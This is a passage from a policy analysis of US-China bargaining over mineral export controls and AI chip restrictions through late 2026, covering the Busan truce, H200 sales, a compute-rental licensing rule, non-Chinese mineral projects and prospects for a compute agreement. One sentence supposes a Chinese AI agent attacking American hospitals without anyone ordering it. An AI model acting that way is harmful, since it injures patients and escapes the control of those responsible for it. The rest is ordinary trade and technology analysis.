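It is less certain that the Affiliates Rule caused the Chinese package. China's National Day holiday ran from 1 to 8 October that year, so MOFCOM had almost no working days between the American rule and its own six notices. Officials must have drafted most of the package earlier. They may have been waiting for a reason to publish it, or planning to publish it before the Busan meeting anyway. If China wanted the October controls for their own sake, it gave up something of value by suspending them.

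The Busan truce covered much more than these two measures. The United States cut a tariff it had linked to fentanyl from 20% to 10% and paused port fees on Chinese ships. China suspended the gallium ban, promised to buy soybeans and agreed to act against fentanyl ingredients. Nobody outside the talks can say exactly which concession was traded for which. Trump's tariff threat gave China a reason to settle too.

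Even so, China did well out of the exchange. Most of the October package had not taken effect when MOFCOM suspended it, whereas the Affiliates Rule had already applied for six weeks. China also kept the April 2025 licensing rule, which had done the actual damage to car factories and made the October threat believable.

In September 2026, the two leaders endorsed an extension of the Kuala Lumpur outcomes. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that both governments formalised it on 9 November. This should keep the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027, when China's suspension of the October notices ends.

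### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% share of the revenue. This went much further than allowing the H20. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles:

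- H200: about 1,979 trillion operations × 8 bits ≈ 15,800
- H20: about 296 trillion operations × 8 bits ≈ 2,400

By this measure, one H200 equals nearly seven H20s. A Chinese company could use the H200 to train large models, a task the H20 is poorly suited to.

The main evidence linking the permission to minerals is that it came soon after the truce, which is weak evidence. China announced no mineral concession in return. The revenue share suggests that money was a motive, and Nvidia's argument about keeping customers from Huawei had already succeeded in July. The mineral controls helped calm relations with China, which may have made the decision possible, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that China traded gallium for H200s.

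China has also made little use of the permission. In November 2026, Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence and described "a paucity of orders" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. Bessent was defending the administration's record on chip controls, so he had a reason to play down the sales, but his account fits the fact that there had been none by late February. For now, the permission mostly gives China a fallback if its domestic chips fall short.

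### How much were minerals responsible?

Washington has given ground on some restrictions and held firm on others. The table compares the main ones.

| American measure | What happened to it | Evidence that minerals were the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, 2022 to 2024 | Still in force, though BIS can now license some Nvidia chips | No general relaxation to explain |
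| Licences for chip-design software, May 2025 | Withdrawn by July 2025 | Strong: officials described the exchange |
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Government promised licences in July 2025 | Disputed: Lutnick and Bessent contradicted each other |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 | Strong: China paused its October package in the same deal |
| Ban on H200 sales to China | Licensed sales allowed since December 2025 | Weak: timing only |

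Trump likes making deals, which explains part of this record. In 2018 he lifted a ban on American sales to the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE at Xi's personal request, complaining of "too many jobs in China lost". China had no gallium or rare-earth licensing to bargain with at the time. He might therefore have relaxed some American export controls in 2025 even if China had never restricted any minerals.

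Tariffs and falling markets gave the United States another reason to seek a truce. Investors had sold American shares and government bonds in April 2025, and the market's fall on 10 October suggested they could do so again. But these pressures better explain why the United States wanted lower tariffs than why it gave up particular export controls. Magnet shortages are a more direct explanation for the software deal. Ford had just closed a factory for a week, and American officials were asking specifically for magnets.

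Rhodium Group distinguishes foundational controls, which the United States imposes to hold back China's chip industry, from transactional controls, which it imposes to trade away. The restrictions on design software were transactional, while the limits on chipmaking machines are foundational. In July 2025 Rhodium expected the machine limits to stay in place even if Washington allowed more chip sales, and so far they have.

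The Affiliates Rule doesn't fit this division neatly. BIS wrote it to close a real gap in its controls and had a draft months before the October dispute, so it was more than a bargaining tool, but China still got it suspended. The suspension is the best evidence that mineral leverage can affect restrictions the United States wants for their own sake, at least while those restrictions are new and few companies have adjusted to them.

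### The November 2026 rule

Washington began taking a harder line in the autumn of 2026. In October it ordered civilian government agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. MOFCOM voiced "resolute opposition", according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). BIS then released the new chip rule on 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

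The rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad because they cannot import them. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, or in other places under a US arms embargo. Companies with a Chinese parent count too, wherever they are located.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). This is low, since the largest AI data centres contain more than 100,000 chips. Morrison Foerster explains that sites count together if they share resources and work as a single system. For example, a company in Japan could rent 500 H200s, or about 7.9 million TPP, to a Chinese customer and stay under the threshold. If it connected them with another 500 in South Korea for the same customer, the total would be 15.8 million and the licensing rule would apply.

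The rule also applies to chips after their original sale. An operator that bought chips to serve local customers may need a licence to use them for Chinese customers later. The rule has no de minimis exception for servers assembled abroad. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

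Enforcement will be hard, because suppliers have to know who rents a data centre's computing power and how much they use. Still, the rule introduces a numerical threshold for access to compute, which a compute regime would also need. One government has set this threshold alone and applied it to its rival's companies.

Domestic politics probably influenced the rule's timing more than China did. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on 12 November that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and Morrison Foerster describes widespread predictions of tough congressional oversight of chip policy. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*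 (2026).

AsiaOne also links the tougher line to Huang's resignation from Nvidia earlier that month, over a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China. Huang disputes that she was a Chinese agent, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The scandal made it harder for the administration to appear lenient about Nvidia's business in China.

Commerce normally writes export controls, but BIS (2026) announced that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent therefore ran the department that wrote the rule while leading the negotiations with China. He must have judged that the truce could survive the rule, or that the rule was worth the risk.

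### Has China retaliated?

China's first response was a threat. On 17 November a foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM was a little more specific, saying that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

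Both ministries said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed. But the official Chinese list of results from the September summit contains no promise about chips. The accusation must be based on the list's general language about respect and stability, or on something the governments have not published.

On 24 November, after the American rule came out, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, as Xinhua reported. The extended pause on the October rare-earth notices is not evidence of the same restraint, because MOFCOM extended it on 9 November, a week before the rule.

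By early December, more than two weeks after the rule took effect, China did not appear to have carried out its threat. In 2025 it had responded to the Affiliates Rule within ten days. China may have retaliated less openly, for example by approving licences more slowly, which would show up only in later trade figures.

Chinese commentators explain this restraint in two ways. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government trade institute, told Global Times that the gallium extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Shen Weizhong, a former foreign ministry official, told AsiaOne that China had learned not to keep its side of a promise all at once. The length of the extensions supports Shen's explanation. MOFCOM originally suspended both measures for a year but has now extended each suspension by only two months. Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.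 China can bargain there over a further extension, and if the talks go badly, it can let the suspensions expire in January without writing a new rule.

China's mineral leverage got one new American restriction suspended in 2025, but it did not prevent a comparable one, the November rule, a year later. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told AsiaOne that China had gained "strategic space" from its summits with Trump, including an easing of the technology embargo. On chips, that judgement looks less secure after 19 November. Washington would be repeating the pattern of 2025 if it suspended the new rule in the coming months in return for mineral supplies. If the rule survives the Miami summit and the January deadlines, China's mineral leverage will look weaker than it did after Busan.

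### What did the two governments agree on AI?

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI became a regular subject. Their May summit in Beijing produced a framework that China calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and a Board of Trade followed. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September meetings together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The most detailed official wording comes from Xi's September visit to Washington.

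China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that China and the United States had discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations. Negotiators could have linked AI and trade, but discussing both in the same consultations does not show that they did.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list from the September summit. It includes two commitments on AI:

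- a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November 2026
- a communication channel for AI incidents

The White House published almost the same text but replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Its version also says the next exchange would take place "by" November rather than "in" November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

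In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the plans and said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The arrangement does not commit either side to slowing AI development, according to a second report on the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

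The incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese company's AI agent began attacking American hospitals without anyone ordering it, a quick warning from Beijing might keep Washington from treating the attack as deliberate. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. A government could also decide that an embarrassing incident was not serious enough to report. It is unclear whether the planned November exchange took place.

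The Shenzhen meeting added an understanding on military AI, although the evidence for it comes from Bessent rather than an official text. He told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He first described the commitment as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", which would leave out a lot, such as a single drone choosing a target. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding appears to extend that principle to conventional forces. Bessent mentioned no way of checking whether either side complies.

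None of these commitments limits the number of chips a country may have, the size of the data centres it may build or the compute a company may use to train a model. Neither government has to declare its data centres or admit inspectors. The September list has no item on compute.

The evidence that China traded minerals for any of this is also weak. The September list contains both the AI commitments and the extension of the trade truce, which covers China's suspensions of its rare-earth controls. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) includes rare-earth supply chains among the keywords for its report on the White House fact sheet, so minerals were probably on the American agenda too. But the published wording does not make one commitment depend on the other. The AI dialogue and the incident channel require very little of either government, so neither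 had much reason to demand a concession in return. If China let its suspensions of mineral controls lapse in January, nothing in the published text would require either side to end the AI talks.

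## How soon could each side do without the other?

Buyers outside China could have enough non-Chinese gallium by about 2028, if two plants now under construction work as planned. American magnet production should grow sharply at about the same time, but heavy rare earths will probably remain a weakness into the 2030s. China already makes usable AI processors, though it is likely to depend on foreign lithography machines until the 2030s. The dates for minerals assume that governments keep funding production outside China, because Chinese producers can undersell almost any new plant.

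### Mineral projects outside China

The largest new gallium project is at an alumina refinery run by the American company Alcoa in Wagerup, Western Australia. In July 2026, Alcoa and the governments of Australia, Japan and the United States confirmed their final investment decision (Venna, 2026, *Alcoa to build gallium plant at Wagerup refinery*). Construction began in August, and the plant is expected to produce up to 10% of world supply, according to Semiconductor Today's *Ground broken on Alcoa-Sojitz Gallium Recovery Project in Western Australia*. Ten percent would be roughly 90 tonnes a year, based on 2025 figures.

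The Greek company Metlen plans to start producing gallium in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). Metlen says this would cover current European demand.

Together the two plants would make about 140 tonnes of gallium a year, enough to replace all of the 94 tonnes China exported in 2022, the last full year before licensing. Governments needed to back only a couple of refineries because the quantities are so small, although in early 2025 the Carnegie Endowment expected gallium to be harder to replace than germanium because China produced so much of the world's supply.

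American gallium production is further off. Indium Corporation, a metals supplier, and Ames National Laboratory announced a research partnership in June 2026. Ames will make test materials in batches of a few hundred grams (Semiconductor Today, *Indium Corp and Ames National Lab team to establish US gallium supply*).

Carnegie sees clearer ways to add germanium supply in Canada and the United States, where the Pentagon is already supporting projects. In August 2025 the smelting company Korea Zinc announced a South Korean plant that would make about 10 tonnes of germanium a year from 2028.

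| Project | Planned output a year | For comparison | Timing and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa–Sojitz gallium, Australia | About 90 tonnes | Nearly five times US consumption | Construction began in August 2026 |
| Metlen gallium, Greece | 50 tonnes | Current European demand | Under construction; starts 2027, full output 2028 |
| Korea Zinc germanium, South Korea | About 10 tonnes | Two-fifths of US imports in 2025 | Announced August 2025; planned for 2028 |
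| MP Materials magnets, United States | 10,000 tonnes | 1.6 times China's sales to the US at the August 2026 rate | Planned for 2028 |

Heavy rare earths are the weakest part of the effort. Chinese plants refine over 99% of them, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions*. The main alternative is the Australian company Lynas, which refines in Malaysia. According to Caixin's *After China Curbs, Japan Secures 75% of Lynas Heavy Rare Earths* (2026), Lynas agreed in March 2026 to reserve 75% of its heavy rare-earth oxide for Japan, which leaves a quarter for everyone else.

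New magnet plants will add to the demand for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium. If MP Materials' planned factory made 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year with an average dysprosium or terbium content of 1%, it would need 100 tonnes of these elements annually, about as much heavy rare earth as the whole United States used in 2025. The factory could therefore end American dependence on Chinese magnets but increase American dependence on Chinese dysprosium.

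Magnet makers can also try to do without dysprosium. The Japanese company Proterial, which supplies Toyota and Honda, set up a production line in 2025 for magnets without dysprosium or terbium. Benchmark says output was due to rise through 2026. Such magnets may suit many car motors, but Benchmark still sees little scope for replacing Chinese rare earths in the short term.

### Why private projects fail

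New producers outside China usually have higher costs. Sojitz, a Japanese trading company, helped finance Lynas. Kosuke Uemura, who runs Sojitz, told Davis and Notoya in *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China* that the cost gap with Chinese refiners was "absolutely unbridgeable". Part of the gap comes from handling waste. Lynas has to manage thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive residue under close public scrutiny, while regulators have often left Chinese refineries alone.

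A high price today doesn't guarantee that a new refinery will be profitable, because the plant takes years to build and has to sell at whatever the price is by then. Suppose a company could refine an oxide for $80 a kilogram when the market price was $100, for an apparent profit of $20. If Chinese refiners with costs of $50 lowered the price to $60 once the plant opened, the company would instead lose $20 a kilogram. An investor who thought the two outcomes equally likely would expect to make nothing, and would still have to pay for the plant. The risk of a price cut could therefore deter the investment even if China never cut its price.

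Mountain Pass in California, the only American rare-earth mine, has already failed once after prices fell. Human Progress' *China’s Rare Earths Aren’t as Rare as You Think* recounts that rare-earth prices spiked in 2011 after China restricted exports, then soon returned to their earlier level. Molycorp, the mine's owner at the time, had borrowed heavily to expand it and went bankrupt in 2015. China need not have planned the fall in prices, since customers were also learning to use less.

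The consultancy Sinolytics makes a similar argument in *Rare earths: Why Europe cannot copy Japan's model*. It says that China can put rival projects under pressure before they reach commercial scale, and that manufacturers in competitive markets will buy from the cheapest supplier.

Metlen's search for customers supports this. Its executive chair, Evangelos Mytilineos, said that European companies had been reluctant to sign long-term contracts, even though the European Investment Bank is lending €90 million towards the company's €295.5 million investment. An unnamed American technology company has agreed to buy about a quarter of the gallium, which would be 12.5 tonnes a year at full output, or two-thirds of US consumption in 2025. A Japanese chemical company will buy up to 16%, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece’s METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*.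 Metlen still has to find buyers for more than half of the gallium.

### How the MP Materials agreement works

MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, signed an agreement with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The agreement guarantees the company a price and sales, and makes the government a shareholder. It centres on a second magnet factory, the 10X Facility, which is due to open in 2028, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*.

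For ten years the government guarantees MP at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the main rare-earth ingredient of magnets. If Chinese refiners push the market price down from $60 to $40, the government's payment rises from $50 to $70 a kilogram and MP's income stays the same. The floor also applies to oxide that MP stores, according to Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*, so the company doesn't have to sell into a weak market. The government shares the gains when prices are high.

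Magnets are about 30% neodymium and praseodymium by weight, so the new factory would need roughly 3,500 tonnes of oxide a year. At a market price of $60 a kilogram, price support for that much oxide would cost taxpayers about $175 million a year. If China cut the price by another $20 a kilogram, the annual cost would rise by $70 million.

The same price cut would cost Chinese miners and refiners far more. If neodymium and praseodymium made up a fifth of China's mine output in 2025, they would lose about $1.1 billion a year in sales. Most of that money would stay in China, because Chinese magnet makers would pay less for their materials. Even so, China could no longer close the American plant just by cutting the price of oxide.

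Because a price floor for oxide doesn't create demand for magnets, the Defense Department promised to ensure that, for ten years, military and commercial customers buy everything the 10X Facility makes. According to Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Status Update summary* (2026), the government also guarantees annual earnings of $140 million before interest, tax and depreciation, rising by 2% a year.

The government also bought $400 million of preferred stock, which it can convert into ordinary shares, and received a warrant to buy more shares at $30.03 each. Together, these could give it about 15% of MP and make it the largest shareholder, according to Adamas Intelligence's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Partnership with the US Department of Defense*. Selling shares suits a company building a factory that will earn nothing for several years, because shares, unlike loans, require no fixed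 repayments. Taxpayers get part of the profit if the plan succeeds. But a government that owns part of, funds and buys from one company may be slow to support a better competitor.

The deal has attracted private customers too. Apple agreed to buy $500 million of magnets from MP's existing factory in Texas (Caixin, *China, U.S. Race to Deny the Other Economic Leverage*, 2025). In November 2026 MP reported an unexpected adjusted quarterly profit (Lazenby, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*, 2026). But a company with a guaranteed price can be profitable even if it can't match Chinese costs.

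MP's price guarantee also does not cover some of the elements now in short supply. It covers neodymium, which China has not put under licence, but not dysprosium, terbium or yttrium. Quartr lists a $150 million government loan to help MP separate heavy rare earths, but a loan does not protect the company if their prices fall. Critics cited by Caixin warn that the United States lacks both large deposits of these elements and plants to separate them.

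### What stockpiles can do

Stockpiles help with short interruptions and give new plants time to open. Brookings' *What lessons can be learned from Japan’s critical minerals strategy* finds that neither government nor company stocks can do much about a long shortage. The usefulness of stockpiles therefore depends on how soon other supply arrives.

Storing enough gallium to last until the new plants open would be cheap. Five years of American consumption is 95 tonnes, which would cost $55 million at the average import price of 2025, or $176 million at the record price of April 2026. But that much would be hard to find, because primary producers outside China made only about nine tonnes in 2025, and Chinese exporters have to name a final user before they can ship. A government that bought most of the remaining supply would also leave less for the companies it was trying to protect.

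In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a mineral stockpile of about $12 billion for manufacturers, financed mostly by a loan from the government's Export-Import Bank. That much money could buy large stocks of the cheaper metals, but the government would still have to wait for someone to produce dysprosium and yttrium or license their export.

### Japan after the 2010 cutoff

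Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths for 16 years. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and Chinese customs officers held up rare-earth shipments for about two months. China denied ordering an embargo, and Japanese customs data show no clear pattern, but Japanese officials and buyers believed they faced an embargo.

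Tatsuya Terazawa, who ran economic policy at Japan's trade ministry, told Davis and Notoya that he had "zero knowledge about rare earths" when a colleague warned him that car production might stop. He assembled a support package of just over $1 billion. In 2011 Sojitz and JOGMEC, the state agency for mineral supplies, provided $250 million in loans and equity to Lynas, which was short of money and struggling to expand its Malaysian refinery. Local opposition to the refinery's radioactive waste then delayed it by months, but the first large shipments reached Japan in 2012.

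Japanese manufacturers also cut their use of rare earths by recycling waste from magnet making, putting less dysprosium in magnets and switching to other materials in some products. These savings came sooner than most of the new mining.

China's share of Japan's direct rare-earth imports fell from over 80% before 2010 to below 60% within a few years, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026) gives the more familiar figures, from 90% to 60%. Either way, Japan made most of its progress early. Wharton adds that China was still the original source of most rare earths sold to Japan, including some that arrived from other countries.

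China's share of Japan's rare earth imports later rose again. The Institute of Energy Economics, a Japanese research body, put it at about 70% in late 2025, according to *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths*. Maekawa and Inajima (2026) calculated from customs figures that it was 76% in January 2026 (*Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports*). Demand had grown faster than non-Chinese supply, and Chinese rare earths were still cheaper.

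Vietnam was the second-largest supplier that month, with 221 tonnes compared with China's 1,127. Malaysia, where Lynas has its refinery, sent just over one tonne. Some Lynas material may reach Japan as metal made in Vietnam, and monthly figures vary a lot. Still, Japan was buying three-quarters of its rare earths from China, even though it had done more than any other country to reduce its dependence on Chinese supply.

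These shares are by weight, and most of that weight is light rare earths, so they understate Japan's exposure. Japanese magnet makers such as Shin-Etsu and TDK still depended on China for the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium.

China tested that dependence in January 2026, when it tightened controls on exports to Japan in a dispute over Taiwan. By July it had exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan since the new rules began, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Germanium exports hardly changed. Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium material in the first half of the year, 82% less than in the same months of 2024, according to Japanese figures in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026). Those figures show no Chinese dysprosium arriving in January, February,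 May or June, which suggests that a little arrived in March and April. The two countries may classify the alloys differently, which could explain the discrepancy.

Japan found some yttrium elsewhere. It imported 204 tonnes of the oxide in the first half of 2026, while China recorded only 18 tonnes of exports to Japan in nine months. Most of the oxide must have come through other countries, although Chinese refiners may have processed it first. Japan's total yttrium imports were still 74% below their 2024 level.

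Manufacturers then began to feel the shortage. By July, corporate filings showed it spreading to the wider economy (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026, *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*). Chinese magnet exports to Japan that month were 52% lower than a year earlier (News On Japan, *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*). The Chinese edition of Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei as admitting that Japan had no quick remedy except to ask China to resume exports. Global Times has an interest in printing that, but the import figures support it.

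RUSI's *Japan's Responses to China's Supply Chain Dominance* argued that economic weakness would make China unwilling or unable to keep up severe controls for long. The current restrictions on Japan have already gone on much longer than those of 2010, which lasted two months.

### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

Carnegie argued in early 2025 that China, by finally using its mineral leverage, could gradually weaken it, because buyers who had ignored the danger would now pay for alternatives. Human Progress goes further and treats the 2010 episode as proof that markets defeat such embargoes. Smugglers moved rare earths through neighbouring countries, refineries changed their catalysts, and magnet makers adjusted their alloys.

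*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* studies China's 2010 restrictions using trade data and an economic model. It finds that cutting off an input can push foreign manufacturers to develop better technology, sometimes enough to leave their industries stronger than before. This would be bad for China, but the finding concerns how foreign industries perform, and an industry can become more competitive while still buying its dysprosium from China, as Japan's did.

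Some conditions that weakened the 2010 embargo have changed. Human Progress attributes the embargo's failure partly to thousands of small miners the government could not police. China has since merged most of the industry into a few large state-controlled groups, and its licensing system tracks foreign users. Japanese companies had also made many of the easy cuts in their rare earth use after 2010, so fewer were left in 2026.

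China can also slow its rivals directly, as it does by banning exports of magnet-making machinery and separation technology. Japan wants to mine rare earths from the seabed near Minamitorishima, a remote Pacific island. *Japan Looks Seaward for Rare-Earth Independence* warns that China could withhold materials from any company that invests there, and that the project probably could not match Chinese prices anyway.

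Gallium gives a rough measure of how long it takes to replace Chinese supply. China began licensing gallium exports in August 2023, Alcoa's plant broke ground three years later, and Metlen expects full production about five years after the first controls. Gallium is one of the easier cases, because a refinery that already handles bauxite can add the equipment. If heavy rare earths took equally long, buyers would have alternatives by 2030. They will probably take longer, since each plant needs suitable ore and hundreds of separation tanks that operators have to learn to run.

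The critics seem right that using a chokepoint weakens it, but a government may still get five years or more of leverage from it first. They are also right that China can lose the chokepoint without losing its large market share. Chipmakers and weapons makers use small quantities and can pay high prices. A few non-Chinese plants could protect them while carmakers kept buying from China, if governments or contracts reserved the supply for them.

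China can make its leverage last longer by using it sparingly. Carnegie notes that China has to avoid hurting its own producers or pushing its customers to work together to find other suppliers. By relaxing its controls, China can lower prices abroad and weaken the incentive to build plants there. The price floor in the MP deal makes this tactic less effective because it protects the company's income if prices fall during a truce.

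### How far has China got with AI chips?

Chinese companies can design AI processors that work in large systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, launched in April 2025, connects 384 of its Ascend 910C chips, and Caixin describes it as a competitor to Nvidia's systems. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, launched a cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun chips the same month. An operator can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, though this uses more electricity and requires faster links between the chips.

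Manufacturing is the harder problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. TrendForce has forecast that domestic suppliers would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. This suggests that production has since grown quickly, although American controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of that market.

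AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep up with the processor. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. MetaX, a Chinese chip designer, was developing the C600 processor for production by domestic suppliers, with memory similar to that in Nvidia's H100. The H100 came out in 2022, so even a successful C600 would use an older generation of memory than the leading companies now use.

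Lithography may hold China back longest. China's most advanced factories use older machines that project deep ultraviolet light. To make fine patterns, the factories expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government reportedly wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even after making a few good chips, the prototype would need more development before it could run all day in a factory.

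Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and may have done the same with the more powerful H200, so weak demand for licensed H200s does not necessarily show that China no longer needs Nvidia. An investor in Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, told Caixin in 2025 that commercially minded customers would still buy the H20 because it was cost-efficient.

Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, at least until the American rule of November 2026. The rule's grace period for existing data centres ends on 17 February 2027, and orders for H200s after that date will be a better test of Chinese self-sufficiency. If companies lose their overseas computing power and still don't order H200s, they probably have enough domestic alternatives or are under strong political pressure to use them.

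### Which dependence ends first?

Politicians have given the shortest estimates. According to Davis and Notoya, Trump said in late 2025 that the United States would have ample rare earths in about a year. That year has passed, and American magnet buyers still rely on China. Bessent's estimate of two years also looks too short for heavy rare earths.

Natalucci and Rebucci report that meaningful independence in mineral processing is at least five years away, even if investment goes well. Counting from August 2026, when they published, the United States would reach it in 2031 at the earliest. They give five to ten years for Chinese design software and lithography, which would put China's independence in those areas between 2031 and 2036. These ranges overlap, and neither measures the leverage one side would keep while the other was still partly dependent.

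By that standard, the United States will probably end its dependence first. Chipmakers and the military could secure enough gallium and magnets from non-Chinese plants by about 2030, and enough heavy rare earths a few years later. Chinese companies may stop needing imported AI processors for most everyday work before then. To match the best foreign chips in large numbers, they would also need advanced memory and lithography, which will probably take longer.

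Japan's experience is a reason to doubt the American dates. Japan had magnet makers, government money and a willing partner in Lynas, yet it still bought most of its rare earths from China 15 years after the 2010 embargo. The United States starts with fewer magnet factories, but it has guaranteed prices as well as lent money, and China's current controls have frightened buyers for longer than the embargo did.

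Surprises could change which side is able to do without the other first. Natalucci and Rebucci mention the unexpected progress of Chinese AI models, including Moonshot's, and the possibility that American rare-earth processing will grow faster than expected. If Chinese developers could get the same results from fewer or weaker chips, American controls would be less effective even without a new lithography machine.

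### What a known end date does to bargaining

Suppose both governments were certain that China's mineral leverage would end in 2030 and America's chip leverage in 2034. China would want to bargain before 2030, while it could still threaten American factories. The United States would have reason to wait, offering short truces until the threat had passed.

Any longer agreement would have the same problem. If Washington promised in 2027 to keep selling certain chips for ten years, China could use mineral controls to punish a broken promise only during the first three years. China would therefore ask for more at the start, such as delivered chips or the permanent repeal of a rule, and the United States would be reluctant to give up something it could not take back.

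China might also be tempted to use its leverage before it disappears. But a severe cutoff would make American and allied governments spend more on replacements, and China would lose its leverage sooner, so the threat is most useful before China carries it out. That may be one reason China suspended the October 2025 package but kept the older licensing rules.

Neither government knows when either side could do without the other, and both have reasons to mislead each other about it. American officials can weaken China's threats by announcing that new mines will soon be ready. Chinese officials can make American chip controls look pointless by discouraging companies from buying H200s. Negotiators would learn more from the amount of dysprosium that refiners outside China deliver and the number of advanced chips that Chinese factories make without foreign machines.

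## Could mutual dependence make a compute agreement possible and enforceable?

Mutual dependence could give each country a way to punish the other for cheating on a compute agreement, but it would provide little else that the agreement would need. The threat of punishment would deter cheating only if the dependence lasted for years, inspectors caught most breaches and neither government thought a lead in AI was worth almost any sacrifice. Timing is also a problem because China's mineral leverage may start to fade around 2030, while the most precise tools for checking what AI chips are doing are unlikely to be in wide use before 2032.

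### What would an agreement need?

An agreement on AI compute needs a limit, a count of the chips, a way to check how their owners use them, and a penalty for breach. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. They set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations used to train a model. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, so the ban would cover new training runs as large as some already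 completed.

The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The American rule of November 2026 starts at about 760 H200s, nearly 50 times as much computing power.

Outsiders can already count many of the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. It has located far fewer chips than it has traced to owners. It looked only for large data centres, and the ones it found hold about 15% of the chips.

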